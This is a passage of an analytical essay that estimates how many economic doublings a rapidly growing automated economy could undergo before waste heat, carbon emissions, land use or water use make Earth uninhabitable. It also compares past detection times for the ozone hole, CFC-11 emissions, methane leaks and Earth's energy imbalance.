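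Most research on these states is about how much brighter the Sun would have to be to cause them. Industrial heat should have roughly the same effect as extra sunlight, since both mainly warm the surface, so the results are easy to convert. One-dimensional models, which treat the atmosphere as a single column of air, predict a moist greenhouse if sunlight becomes 1.5% stronger. The Earth would then absorb about 3.6 more watts per square metre, an increase that waste heat would match after about 6.5 doublings from today's level.

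Three-dimensional models, which also simulate winds and clouds, put the threshold higher. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte et al., 2013) found that a runaway starts when average sunlight rises from 341 to about 375 watts per square metre. Earth absorbs about 70% of sunlight, so it would absorb 24 more watts per square metre, which takes 9.2 doublings. *Dependence of the onset of the runaway greenhouse effect* (2018) cites a model by Wolf and Toon in which the moist greenhouse appears at 119% of present sunlight, which is about 46 more absorbed watts per square metre, or 10.2 doublings.

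The highest of these estimates is almost 50 times the lowest, but in doublings they range only from 6.5 to 12. The three-dimensional results in the middle look more credible than either end. An economy doubling every year would go from the lowest estimate to the highest in under six years.

### Nachtrieb and Smith's 67 years

A more widely quoted figure for waste heat is 67 years. It comes from Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. Robert Nachtrieb works at MIT's business school and Steven Smith at the rocket company Blue Origin. They define the "Kelvin limit" as the point at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water, and write the time needed to reach it as

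t = k/r

Let r be the continuous growth rate and k the natural logarithm of the factor by which energy use must grow. The calculated value of k is about 10, which corresponds to energy use about 22,000 times today's. At 15% growth, dividing k by r gives about 67 years.

k is 10 for a planet that starts at 255 K, the temperature the Earth would have with no greenhouse effect. If it starts from its actual 288 K, k falls to 9.3 and the time to about 62 years. The growth rate is a bigger problem. Data centres' electricity use has grown about 15% a year over the last five years, but Nachtrieb and Smith apply that rate to all the energy the world uses, 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). By their own count, AI used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If only AI's use grew at 15% a year, boiling would come about 40 years later.

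*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post on Nachtrieb and Smith's paper, points out that 67 years is an upper bound, since the planet would become uninhabitable long before its surface boiled. On the same 15% path, the simple equation gives 6 K of warming after about 42 years. The post is wrong to suggest that the estimate leaves out the energy needed to build the data centres, because Nachtrieb and Smith start from the whole world's energy use.

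The 67-year figure rests on an unlikely assumption about present-day AI, but the formula also applies to a fully automated economy. If that economy doubled every year, Earth would warm from 288 K to the boiling point of water in about 13 years.

### Which fuels could supply that much heat

To reach these heat levels, an economy would need an energy source that could supply several hundred times today's use. Uranium burned in today's reactors would not be enough. The uranium resources Nachtrieb and Smith list would meet the world's present energy use for about nine years, and in the central case they would last less than three doublings. Reactors that breed their own fuel could get perhaps a hundred times as much energy from the same uranium, enough for about nine doublings.

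Fusion could supply far more energy. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the deuterium in seawater, a heavy form of hydrogen, holds more than 20 million times the energy of all the coal, oil, gas and uranium they list. But no commercial fusion plant exists, so an industrial explosion would probably not begin by overheating the planet directly. Waste heat becomes the main danger if machines develop fusion or breeder reactors on a huge scale, or collect sunlight in space and beam it to Earth.

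Solar power on the ground heats the planet less because sunlight that falls on a field turns into heat anyway. A panel sends part of that energy to a factory, where it becomes heat slightly later. In a speculative preprint, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) therefore describe solar and wind power as thermodynamically safe.

Solar panels add some heat to the planet because they are darker than much of the ground they cover. If desert sand reflects 35% of sunlight and a panel reflects 10%, the panel adds heat equal to 25% of the sunlight that falls on it. If it turns 20% of that sunlight into electricity, it adds 1.25 units of heat for each unit of electricity, compared with about three for a nuclear power station. A panel adds much less heat on dark ground or at sea.

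The limit for solar power is the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which Nachtrieb and Smith put at 5.5 million exajoules a year. Energy use could double 13 times before reaching this limit, but only with perfect panels and no atmosphere. About 185 watts per square metre reach the ground on average. Panels that convert a fifth of that sunlight and cover all land would supply about 275 times today's energy use, or eight doublings. Covering the oceans as well would add fewer than two more.

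Ground-based solar power could still make the planet very hot. If panels covered so much of the Earth that it reflected no sunlight, the simple equation gives about 26 K of warming, which is below the 42 K level but far above 6 K.

Forethought estimated that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion robots. Spread over the planet, that power is about 20 watts per square metre, almost exactly the waste heat that causes 6 K of warming in the simple equation. Solar panels could supply it while adding much less new heat than that, but fusion would add the full 20 watts per square metre. Forethought also says that world energy use could grow by three to four orders of magnitude, or 10 to 13 doublings. This is a reasonable estimate of supply, but most of the heat thresholds lie within or below that range.

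### Fossil carbon

Unlike waste heat, carbon dioxide accumulates, and much of it stays in the air for centuries. Warming therefore depends on the total people have ever released. The IPCC's best estimate is about 0.45 °C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C.

People release about 38 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels. If emissions grow at a continuous rate r, the total released after t years is

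total = (38/r) × (e^(rt) − 1) billion tonnes

In the central case r is 0.693, so the economy would release a total of 55 × (2^t − 1) billion tonnes in t years. After five years the total would be about 1,700 billion tonnes, enough for a further 0.8 °C of warming. After seven years it would be about 7,000 billion tonnes, and the further warming would be about 3 °C. The further warming would reach 6 °C after 7.9 years, when the total was about 13,300 billion tonnes.

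Slower growth reaches the same carbon dioxide total in fewer doublings, because each doubling lasts longer and more of the gas builds up during it. A further 6 °C of warming takes 6.4 doublings in the slow case, 7.9 in the central case and 11.5 in the fast case. Fewer doublings don't make the slow economy more dangerous, because it takes 19 years to cause that warming, compared with less than one year for the fast economy.

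This calculation assumes that the growing economy keeps today's fuel mix. It also applies the IPCC's rule well beyond the range where scientists are most confident in it, so the 6 °C dates are rougher than those for 2 °C.

A shortage of fossil fuels wouldn't prevent the warming. Oil would run short early, but *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* describes coal as geologically unconstrained. Nachtrieb and Smith list about 21 trillion tonnes of coal. Burning all the coal, oil and gas on their list would release roughly 55 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about four times the amount needed for a further 6 °C of warming. Their figures count everything thought to be in the ground. Mining companies could profitably extract only a small part of it today, though free labour would make more of it worth extracting.

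Goldblatt and Watson think carbon emissions are unlikely to cause a runaway greenhouse, because the extra warming doesn't raise absorbed sunlight above the limit on the heat Earth can radiate to space. They don't rule out an abrupt change to a moist greenhouse, which they call dire. The most reliable thresholds for carbon are therefore heat, crop failure and extinction, which come first.

### Land, water and toxic releases

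An economy powered by solar panels would avoid carbon emissions but run short of land. Crops cover about a tenth of the world's land, and panels covering an equal area would supply about 27 times today's energy use, or 4.8 doublings. The panels could go in deserts first, so they would not necessarily replace crops. But most of the remaining land is forest, pasture, mountain or ice, and after another 3.3 doublings the panels would need all the land in the world.

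Factories, mines and roads also take up land. Built-up areas cover roughly 1% of the world's land. If they grew in step with output, they would cover as much as today's cropland after 3.3 doublings. They could grow more slowly, because much of that 1% is housing, which an automated economy would not need to multiply, and factories can be built upwards. There is no agreed threshold at which clearing land would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The closest is the point at which people could no longer grow enough food, which depends on which land industry takes.

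Fresh water use has clear local limits but no known global limit. Industry and power stations withdraw about 800 cubic kilometres a year, and the world's rivers and aquifers renew about 40,000. Industrial withdrawals would equal the whole renewable supply after 5.6 doublings. Long before then, rivers in dry regions would stop reaching the sea. This calculation overstates industrial water use in one way, because power stations return most of the water they take.

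Water is also the easiest shortage to solve with energy. Desalinating 40,000 cubic kilometres of seawater would take about 500 exajoules, which is most of the energy people use today but under 1% of what an economy 100 times larger would use. Such an economy could supply people with drinking water even if it had ruined the rivers, but whether it would do so depends on who controls it.

Doublings are hardest to count for toxic releases. No single quantity measures these releases, and for most industrial chemicals nobody knows what concentration would do serious harm across the planet, so there is no catastrophic level from which to calculate a number of doublings. Pollution could also grow faster than output, as Binder's figures for copper illustrate. Ore averages about 0.5% copper today, so a tonne of copper takes about 200 tonnes of ore. In an economy ten times larger, he expects ore at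 the margin to contain about 0.15% copper, so a tonne would take nearly 670 tonnes of ore. At that grade, producing ten times as much copper would leave over 30 times as much crushed rock, often containing toxic metals and acid. Switching to aluminium would avoid some of this.

In Critch's stories, atmospheric oxygen also runs out. The air holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning every fossil fuel on Nachtrieb and Smith's list would use up about 4% of it. Breathing would then feel as it does a few hundred metres higher up. Warming would kill people long before a fuel-burning economy used up their oxygen, so depleting it would require some other chemical process on a vast scale.

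The table lists the thresholds that can be calculated and gives the number of doublings for the central case. For carbon, that number is different in the other two cases.

| Threshold | Doublings from today (central case) | Slow case | Central case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels cover an area equal to all cropland | 4.8 | 14 years | 4.8 years | 4.8 months |
| Carbon: a further 2 °C | 6.4 | 14 years | 6.4 years | 10 months |
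| Waste heat: moist greenhouse, one-dimensional models | 6.5 | 19 years | 6.5 years | 6.5 months |
| Waste heat: 6 K, at the IPCC's rate of warming | 7.6 | 23 years | 7.6 years | 7.6 months |
| Carbon: a further 6 °C | 7.9 | 19 years | 7.9 years | 12 months |
| Waste heat: 6 K, simple equation | 9.0 | 27 years | 9.0 years | 9.0 months |
| Waste heat: runaway or moist greenhouse, three-dimensional models | 9.2 to 10.2 | 28 to 31 years | 9 to 10 years | 9 to 10 months |
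| Waste heat: 42 K, simple equation | 12.1 | 36 years | 12 years | 12 months |
| Waste heat: boiling | 13.4 | 40 years | 13 years | 13 months |

### Physical delay

The dates in the table for warming are the times at which the cause becomes large enough. The temperature follows later, because the oceans take a long time to warm. A rough calculation treats the top 100 metres of the sea as a single tank of water. Warming it by 1 K takes about 9.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, sustained for a year. Call this number C. Call the heat added by industry F, and let λ be the extra heat that the planet sheds for each degree it warms, which is about 1.3 watts per square metre at the IPCC's rate. If F grows at a continuous rate r, the temperature rise settles into the pattern

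temperature rise = F / (λ + C × r)

If F stayed constant for long enough, the temperature would rise by F/λ. The extra term, C × r, represents heat still going into the water. At 3% growth this term is small, and the planet has reached about 82% of its eventual warming. It has reached about 37% in the slow case, about 17% in the central case, and less than 2% in the fast case. Including the deep ocean, which the calculation leaves out, would lower the first figures further. The last figure is too low for land, which warms much faster than the sea.

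The delay gives people more time before the damage arrives, but it also hides how much is coming. In the central case, thermometers would show 1 K of warming from industrial heat when the planet was already on course for about 6 K. Actual warming would lag the figures in the table by about 2.6 doublings.

Halting growth at that moment would not prevent the other 5 K of warming. If the machines kept running at a constant size, the tank would warm by about two-thirds of that amount in seven years and most of it within 20. Only shutting industry down would prevent the rest. The planet would then cool if waste heat had caused the warming, but carbon dioxide already released would stay in the air. The IPCC's best estimate is that the temperature roughly stops rising once carbon emissions reach zero, and then stays near its peak for centuries.

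In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), Zhu and Zhu claim that accumulating heat will breach critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years, even if the planet's energy imbalance stays constant. This imbalance, the difference between the heat the Earth absorbs and the heat it sends out, is now roughly one watt per square metre. Even if all of that heat stayed in the top 100 metres of the sea, the water would warm by about 0.7 K in 6.5 years. That could cross a limit chosen by policy, but it would not make the planet uninhabitable. AI has contributed little to the imbalance so far, since its electricity use adds about a ten-thousandth of a watt per square metre.

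### Would growth on Earth end first?

Several writers expect other constraints to stop the growth before it reaches any of these levels. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025), a post on the blog Technosphere, argues that explosive growth in AI can't cause explosive economic growth, because physical constraints tighten too quickly. This may be true in the long run, though the table shows that the long run could be short. But people would reach these limits before machines did. Computer chips routinely run at temperatures that would kill a person, and a solar farm doesn't need rain, so an economy could keep growing for several doublings after the climate had become intolerable for people.

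Energy shortages could act sooner. Nachtrieb and Smith name four things that could slow AI's growth: rising electricity prices, more efficient hardware, a shift from training models to running them, and a shortage of human-written text to train on. The last two concern today's AI companies and would do little to slow a steel mill run by robots. Expensive electricity would slow growth, but it would also make power stations the most profitable thing to build. Binder estimates that an economy that gives up fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one, which is a fair guess at the result. That slower pace would nearly double the number of years before each heat threshold but leave the number of doublings unchanged. The fossil fuels on Nachtrieb and Smith's list could run the whole economy for about 9.5 doublings in the central case, which is longer than the climate would stay safe.

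The paper's simulation shows that a limit on energy supply does little to protect habitability. In it, AI's energy use grows at 15% a year and everyone else's at 2%. Solar panels cover the Earth's land by about 2100, and fusion sustains growth until the deuterium runs out in 2200. The simulation leaves out climate change, so growth continues for decades after the point when, according to the paper's own formula, the surface would have boiled.

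Moving industry into space would remove the heat problem, and some companies already have plans. Nachtrieb and Smith note that SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres. But cooling is difficult in space because there is no air or water to carry heat away, as Zhu and Zhu explain, so a data centre in orbit can lose heat only by radiation. At room temperature, a flat radiator facing empty space on both sides would need to cover about one square kilometre for each gigawatt. Zhu and Zhu add that each satellite must run long enough to make up for the heat of its own launch.

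An economy several hundred times the size of today's could probably afford all this, and its owners would lose little by moving their growth off the planet a few years early. But as long as a new factory on the ground earns more than it costs, somebody has a reason to build it, even if others are building in orbit. A move into space would protect the Earth only if growth here were also limited, or if space became the cheaper place to build within about the first five to nine doublings, and nobody has shown that space would become cheaper that soon.

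Better methods could also reduce the energy that growth requires. Zhu and Zhu give the example of more than 40,000 large ships at sea, whose routes AI could plan using a tiny fraction of the energy that poor routes waste. They expect such savings to exceed AI's own energy use at first, but warn that an unrestrained AI-run economy would eventually reinvest the savings and use more energy than before. The Technosphere post makes the same objection.

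Even without that rebound, efficiency has a limited effect on the dates. Halving the energy needed for each unit of output delays the thresholds by one doubling, which is a year in the central case. To hold energy use steady, the economy would have to halve its energy per unit of output every year, but the world has usually improved by one or two per cent a year. Some processes also have a minimum energy requirement set by physics. Freeing the iron in a tonne of steel from its ore takes at least about 7 gigajoules, and steelmakers who start from ore now use around 20. Steelworks operating at that minimum would postpone the thresholds by about a doubling and a half.

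## Measuring how long Earth monitoring takes to notice something new

People have to notice a harmful change and work out its cause before they can stop it. In the central case, the economy doubles every year that this takes, and only about 5 to 13 doublings separate today's economy from the thresholds in the table. Scientists have discovered several kinds of industrial damage in the past, and the dates are well recorded, so it's possible to estimate how many doublings would happen before detection.

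Detection has five stages: measuring the quantity, processing the readings into usable figures, separating the change from natural variation, finding the cause and persuading other experts. The measuring stage lasts as long as the interval between observations, which may be a day for a satellite or a year for something that happens only in spring. If no instrument exists, it lasts until somebody builds one. Processing time depends on computers and staff, and could be most of a year in the early 1980s but is often hours now.

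Natural variation is harder to deal with, because scientists must wait until the change is larger than the variation. In the test, natural variation mostly determines M, the lowest detectable level, and the other stages make up the detection time after the change reaches M. To find the cause, scientists have to rule out other explanations, sometimes using aircraft or expeditions. Agreement among scientists depends on peer review and conferences, either of which can take more than half a year.

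### The Antarctic ozone hole

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine there and destroy some of the ozone. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), both NASA scientists, recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that models predicted a small loss, about 1% a decade averaged over the globe, with the first signs at an altitude of about 40 km. Their paper describes the events from NASA's perspective.

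In May 1985, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported that spring ozone had fallen considerably over Halley, a British research station in Antarctica. The paper suggested that chlorine was responsible. Satellite data later showed that the lowest October ozone values over the region had dropped by 40% between 1979 and 1985.

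The decline appears in the data about five years before the paper, though nobody noticed it at the time. *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, a late-1980s expert assessment by Hartmann, Watson and colleagues, gives October averages for the band between 70 and 80 degrees south in Dobson units, 100 of which equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick. The average was between 306 and 337 units in 1970–1972 and 333 in 1979. It dropped to 270 in 1980, followed by 266 in 1981, 283 in 1982, 245 in 1983 and 240 in 1984. One low year proves little, and 1982 brought a partial recovery, but by October 1983 the drop was hard to mistake for natural variation. Nobody published it for another 19 months.

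Processing the data caused much of the delay. At Halley, observers wrote their readings on paper, and staff in Britain converted them with slide rules or log tables. A backlog built up, covering the decade in which ozone began to fall. Jonathan Shanklin, who wrote the computer programs that cleared it, prepared a graph for a public open day in 1983 to reassure visitors that ozone hadn't changed. Overall it hadn't, but the spring values seemed to get lower each year.

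NASA had far better coverage. Its Nimbus 7 satellite had carried two ultraviolet ozone instruments since October 1978. Contamination damaged both within a year, and NASA did not find a way to correct the total ozone figures until about 1983. Slow computers and a lack of digital links for the data put processing about nine months behind. Bhartia and McPeters say the team processed the October 1983 data in June 1984. Gavin Schmidt (2017) says in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, a post on the climate science blog RealClimate, that processing began in August.

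The popular story that NASA's software threw the low readings away, and that nobody at NASA knew about them until the British paper came out, is only partly true. The software calculated total ozone by comparing each measurement with 21 standard atmospheric profiles, which ranged from 200 to 650 units. It flagged totals far outside that range as unreliable, and Gavin Schmidt gives the lower cut-off as 180. The later assessment puts the lowest October value in the southern band at 186 in 1982 and 166 in 1983, so the flags piled up in the same year that the decline became unmistakable. According to Bhartia and McPeters, the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days.

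NASA's scientists suspected the satellite first, as scientists usually do when a reading looks impossible, and looked for a ground station to check it against. The South Pole station, which had a good reputation, had reported about 300 units, roughly twice the satellite figure. Its figures were wrong because someone there had read the wrong channels on the instrument, and the station's scientists withdrew them in 1986. Halley's readings would have settled the matter, but the British hadn't sent them to the international archive. NASA got confirmation only when the South Pole's October 1984 data arrived. In December it submitted a summary for a conference to be held the following August, and the British paper appeared between those dates.

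Shanklin wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether its satellites confirmed the low values. His letter went to a centre that worked with balloons and rockets, and there is no record that anyone there contacted the satellite team. The team couldn't have helped him, because it hadn't yet processed that spring's data.

People still had to agree on a cause, and Hartmann and colleagues describe three theories. Chlorine and bromine from industrial chemicals might be destroying the ozone, winds might be lifting ozone-poor air from below, or solar activity might be producing nitrogen oxides that destroyed it. Scientists couldn't decide between these theories using existing data, so they organised expeditions to Antarctica. Aircraft measurements showed that gases from the lower atmosphere stayed roughly constant during September while ozone disappeared, which was strong evidence against the wind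 theory. Nitrogen compounds were scarce where the solar theory required them to be abundant. Gavin Schmidt considers the 1987 flights definitive evidence for chlorine as the cause.

Scientists took about seven years from the first October of low ozone to agree on the cause. Schmidt thinks that today they would share the data immediately and publish together, though they might still argue about the cause. Better data handling would probably have saved most of the 19 months between October 1983 and publication. It would have saved less of the remaining time, because the ozone hole forms once a year and faster computing can't shorten the wait for a second one.

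### The unexpected return of CFC-11

Governments agreed to phase out CFCs under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and reported production was close to zero from 2006. One of these gases, CFC-11, stays in the air for about 50 years, and old insulating foam still contains large amounts of it. The concentration in the air should therefore fall slowly for decades as the foam leaks less and less.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) used air samples from remote sites to show that the concentration of CFC-11 was falling more slowly than before. It dropped by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only about 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. Co-author Rigby, in the blog post *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*, calls this slowdown surprising because since 2010 the treaty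 has allowed essentially no new production for uses that release the gas.

The instruments picked up the slowdown without difficulty, but explaining it took more work. CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the ozone. A slower decline could therefore mean higher emissions, slower destruction, or a change in how air moves between the stratosphere and the air below. Montzka's team had three reasons to believe in higher emissions:

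- Most emissions come from the Northern Hemisphere, and the difference in concentration between north and south had grown by 50%.
- At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air that was rich in CFC-11 was also rich in industrial gases typical of eastern Asia. This pattern appeared only after 2012.
- Simulations that held emissions constant couldn't reproduce the growing difference between the hemispheres.

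The simple estimate was an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. The simulations also showed that unusual air circulation had exaggerated the slowdown in 2014–2016, so the true increase might be only half as large. Circulation had much less effect in 2017. The scientists therefore became more confident partly because another year of weather had passed, and more computing could not have shortened that wait.

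The researchers then considered whether the gas could be leaking from old foam. The leak rate would have had to double over 15 years, which seemed improbable, so the most likely remaining explanation was unreported new production. The journal received the paper in November 2017 and published it in May 2018, about five and a half years after emissions began to rise.

An earlier hint was that the decline never sped up after 2002, although models had predicted it would. Montzka and colleagues say this suggests a gap in scientists' understanding that goes back to the early 2000s. People find it harder to notice a new discrepancy when a model has already been slightly wrong for a decade.

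Samples from Hawaii could narrow the source to eastern Asia but not to a province. In 2019, an international team led by Rigby used stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of China's industrial regions, to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They couldn't locate the source of the rest because few stations elsewhere are close enough to industrial areas. Follow-up studies in 2021 found that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to the level of 2008–2012. By then, unreported production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the stock of gas that had yet to escape from foam and equipment.

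An industry that doubled every year would grow about 45-fold in five and a half years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the scientists, since a source growing that fast would have stood out earlier than one that rose by a quarter and stayed there. Even so, the case was close to ideal for detection, because the scientists knew the gas, had sampled it for decades, and needed to explain a change in only one number.

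### Methane leaks

Individual methane leaks are much easier to find. Methane absorbs certain wavelengths of infrared light, so a satellite can photograph a large plume, which can often be traced to a particular well or pipe. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which combines data from more than a dozen satellites, uses AI to help find the plumes, and alerts governments and companies. Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues report in *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (2026) that MARS sends alerts within 15 days of the observation. An economy that doubles every year grows by about 3% in 15 days.

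Most alerts go unanswered. By early 2026, MARS had reported more than 5,600 plumes from over 1,500 oil and gas sites in 34 countries, according to Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues. Operators or governments had explained the cause and status of emissions at just over 170 of those sites, and had effectively fixed nearly 25. In June, UNEP (2026) put the response rate at 13% of alerts. UNEP counts a response when somebody investigates and sends information back, whether or not anyone repairs the leak. Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks* (2025) reported that the rate had risen from 1% to 12% in the year to October 2025, so it barely moved in the following eight months.

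A later UNEP release, dated 12 November and carried in Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026), was more encouraging. It counted 46 fixed sources in 13 countries. Thirteen countries now answer at least 80% of their alerts, and nine of those answer all of them. The release gave no new global response rate.

Part of the reason for the low number of repairs is innocent. Governments and companies report to MARS that most of the plumes come from short events that their permits allow, such as planned maintenance or emergency releases. Some repairs take months or years, and MARS doesn't count temporary fixes. But 87% of alerts go unanswered, so nobody outside the companies can check how much of the total these explanations cover.

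The 15 days also don't include the time a leak ran before a suitable satellite existed. UNEP reports that a leak in Algeria had been going on for decades before operators repaired it after a MARS alert. MARS is fast because people spent years building satellites that detect methane and learning which sites to look at. Finding the cause of changes in global methane has been much harder. Methane's atmospheric concentration began rising again in 2007 after several level years, and scientists still disagree about how much of the rise comes from wetlands, livestock and fossil fuels.

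### Earth's energy imbalance

The planet's energy imbalance is the most direct measure of global heating. NASA's CERES instruments have measured it from orbit since 2000. Their readings are steady from year to year but could be several watts per square metre too high or too low, and the imbalance is only about one watt per square metre. Scientists therefore adjust the satellite figures to match the ocean heating measured by thousands of drifting floats, which have covered most of the ocean only since about 2005.

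In 2021, Norman Loeb of NASA and his colleagues compared satellite and ocean records of Earth's energy imbalance from mid-2005 to mid-2019. Both showed the imbalance growing by about 0.5 watts per square metre per decade. The uncertainty was 0.47, so fourteen years of data were barely enough to establish that it was growing.

A standard calculation shows why it took so long. Suppose a quantity rises by b each year and also varies at random by about s from year to year. After n years, the uncertainty in the measured trend is about 3.5 × s/n^1.5. The trend is twice as large as its uncertainty, which is a common standard for believing it, when

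n ≈ (7 × s/b)^(2/3)

Here b, the growth rate of the imbalance, is 0.05 watts per square metre a year. If s is about 0.3, detecting the growth would take 12 years. If the imbalance grew ten times as fast, detection would take 2.6 years. The time it took to detect slow changes in the past therefore overstates how long a fast one would stay hidden.

Loeb's team attributed the growth mainly to clouds and sea ice reflecting less sunlight, and to more greenhouse gas and water vapour holding in heat. Warming itself, cleaner ship fuel and natural variation probably all contributed to the change in clouds, but more than five years after the finding, scientists still disagree about how much each contributed.

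If some industrial waste heat went into the sea, the ocean would warm faster than the satellite figures implied. CERES measures the sunlight that the Earth absorbs and the heat that leaves it, but heat from a reactor starts inside the climate system. Scientists would surely suspect a faulty instrument first, as NASA did in 1984.

Suppose nobody could dismiss the mismatch once it reached half a watt per square metre. Waste heat would reach that level after about 3.6 doublings of today's energy use. Four more doublings would bring it to 8 watts per square metre, enough to cause 6 K of warming at the IPCC's rate. In the central case, those four doublings would take four years. If people spent two of those years establishing the cause, as they did after the ozone hole became public, they would have two left to halt the growth.

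### Changes nobody is looking for

In the methane and CFC-11 cases, scientists already knew how to measure the pollutants and had reasons to watch them. The ozone hole was partly unexpected. Instruments measured ozone every day, but nobody was looking for a collapse over Antarctica in spring. British scientists had concluded that January was the best month to look for a trend because ozone varied least then. In the early 1980s, the British Antarctic Survey considered cutting its ozone programme at Halley to save money because nothing seemed to be changing.

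Many industrial chemicals are not routinely measured. PFOS, a long-lasting "forever chemical" used in stain repellents and firefighting foam, went into production around 1950. Chemists did not report that it had spread through wildlife around the world until 2001, after laboratory instruments had become sensitive enough to find it. Nearly all of those roughly 50 years passed before anyone made the right measurement.

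An automated economy would probably invent many new materials and processes, so some of its harmful effects could be ones nobody is looking for. Scientists can't monitor every substance, and even a general-purpose instrument reports only what its software allows for. But they can keep the data and samples they collect. NASA stored the ozone readings it had flagged, which let it reprocess the whole record, and laboratories keep old air samples so they can reanalyze them. Scientists can use these archives to find when a change started, but only once they know what to look for.

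### Watching industry instead of nature

People could also look for the growth itself, which might be visible long before any damage. World energy use normally rises by 1% or 2% a year. Suppose an automated sector used 2% of the world's energy, about 400 gigawatts, and doubled every year. Its next doubling would add another 2%, making the total rise at least twice the usual one. Analysts would see that in national energy statistics within about a year, even if each country reported only its own total.

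At that point, 13.3 doublings would remain before waste heat caused 6 K of warming at the IPCC's rate, compared with four when the heat became visible in the energy imbalance. No realistic improvement in climate instruments could make that much difference.

| Sign that people notice | Doublings left before 6 K | Slow case | Central case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated sector uses 2% of world energy | 13.3 | 40 years | 13 years | 13 months |
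| Waste heat reaches half a watt per square metre | 4 | 12 years | 4 years | 4 months |

Carbon dioxide falls between the two. The yearly rise in its concentration varies naturally by around half a part per million, or about 4 billion tonnes. Slightly less than half of what people emit stays in the air, so to match that variation a new source would have to release nearly 9 billion tonnes a year, almost a quarter of today's fossil fuel emissions. Fuel statistics would show the same growth three or four doublings earlier.

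Different observers would see different signs. Grid operators know about every large customer, but a factory with its own power station may never appear in their figures. Researchers have to estimate even Bitcoin miners' electricity use indirectly. Commercial satellites photograph most land often enough to show mines, solar farms and factories being built, and the pictures are for sale. Hiding 400 gigawatts of power stations from satellites would be nearly impossible. Customs officials would see early purchases of machine tools and chips, but trade data would become less informative as the sector began to make its own. In Critch's stories, auditors find no paper trail by that stage, though satellite photographs of the sites would still exist.

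The CFC cases suggest two weaknesses in relying on industrial evidence. First, production can go unreported. Reported CFC-11 production was close to zero in years when somebody was making thousands of tonnes, and air samples exposed the discrepancy. Second, production figures can show that something is growing quickly, but not which of its effects will be dangerous. In the 1970s and 1980s, chemists knew roughly how much CFC industry was making and had correctly identified the danger, but they predicted a small ozone loss in the wrong part of the atmosphere.

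People might not treat growth as a warning. A country whose electricity use was rising fast would look successful, and its government would have little reason to investigate. In the central case, energy statistics would give people another nine years only if they had decided beforehand that rapid growth alone was a reason to act.

### The observing system in 2025 and 2026

The estimates above assume that today's instruments keep working. Several new ones reached orbit in 2025. Japan launched GOSAT-GW, which measures carbon dioxide and methane, in June. Europe launched weather satellites carrying Sentinel-4 and Sentinel-5, which measure ozone and other gases, in July and August. The United States and India launched NISAR, a radar satellite that maps changes in the land surface through cloud and darkness, in July. UNEP plans to add methane data from Carbon Mapper's satellites to MARS, with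 support from Bloomberg Philanthropies, and has extended methane alerts to coal mines and waste sites.

Controllers lost contact with MethaneSAT in June 2025, 15 months after the Environmental Defense Fund launched it to measure methane across whole oil and gas fields. NASA's Terra, Aqua and Aura satellites, launched between 1999 and 2004, no longer have enough fuel to hold their original orbits. Terra and Aqua carry the oldest CERES instruments. Aura carries an instrument that measures the chlorine compounds that destroy ozone, and no other instrument in orbit measures the same range of chemicals over the whole globe every day.

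Newer satellites also carry CERES, and NASA plans to launch a successor called Libera in 2027. The instruments' operating periods need to overlap because readings from two of them can differ by much more than the imbalance changes in a decade. If one failed before the next had started, scientists couldn't tell whether a change in the readings came from the planet or the new instrument.

Funding for Earth monitoring has been less secure than the hardware. In 2025, the White House proposed cutting NASA's Earth science budget by about half and ending two missions that measure carbon dioxide from space. It also proposed to end funding for the government climate research that supports the Mauna Loa Observatory, whose air samples helped to reveal the CFC-11 emissions. Halley's ozone programme had faced a similar threat, but this time scientists already knew what the instruments were for. Congress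 rejected most of the proposed cuts in January 2026.

Designing, building and launching a new research satellite usually takes five to ten years. In the central case, most of the time available would be gone before people could launch an instrument designed for a newly discovered harm, unless automated factories were building the satellites too. People would mostly have to rely on the instruments already running when the growth began.

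### Detection times by type of change

Each time in the table runs from the start of the change to the finding in the second column. The last column shows how much an economy that doubles every year would grow in that time. Except for industrial growth, the times come from past changes that were mostly slow, so the growth figures are upper estimates for anything that rises as fast as the economy. The time for industrial growth is an estimate because no such growth has happened.

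| Type of change | Finding | Time | Growth at a one-year doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large leak of a gas that satellites already watch for | Alert after a satellite observes a methane plume | Up to 15 days, plus any years before a suitable satellite existed | 3% |
| Rapid industrial growth | Unusual rise in national energy statistics | About 1 year | 2 times |
| Unexpected drop in something that instruments already measure | Ozone hole published | About 4½ years | 23 times |
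| Unexpected drop in something that instruments already measure | Chlorine confirmed as the cause of the ozone hole | About 7 years | 128 times |
| New emissions of a known, regulated gas | CFC-11 increase published | About 5½ years | 45 times |
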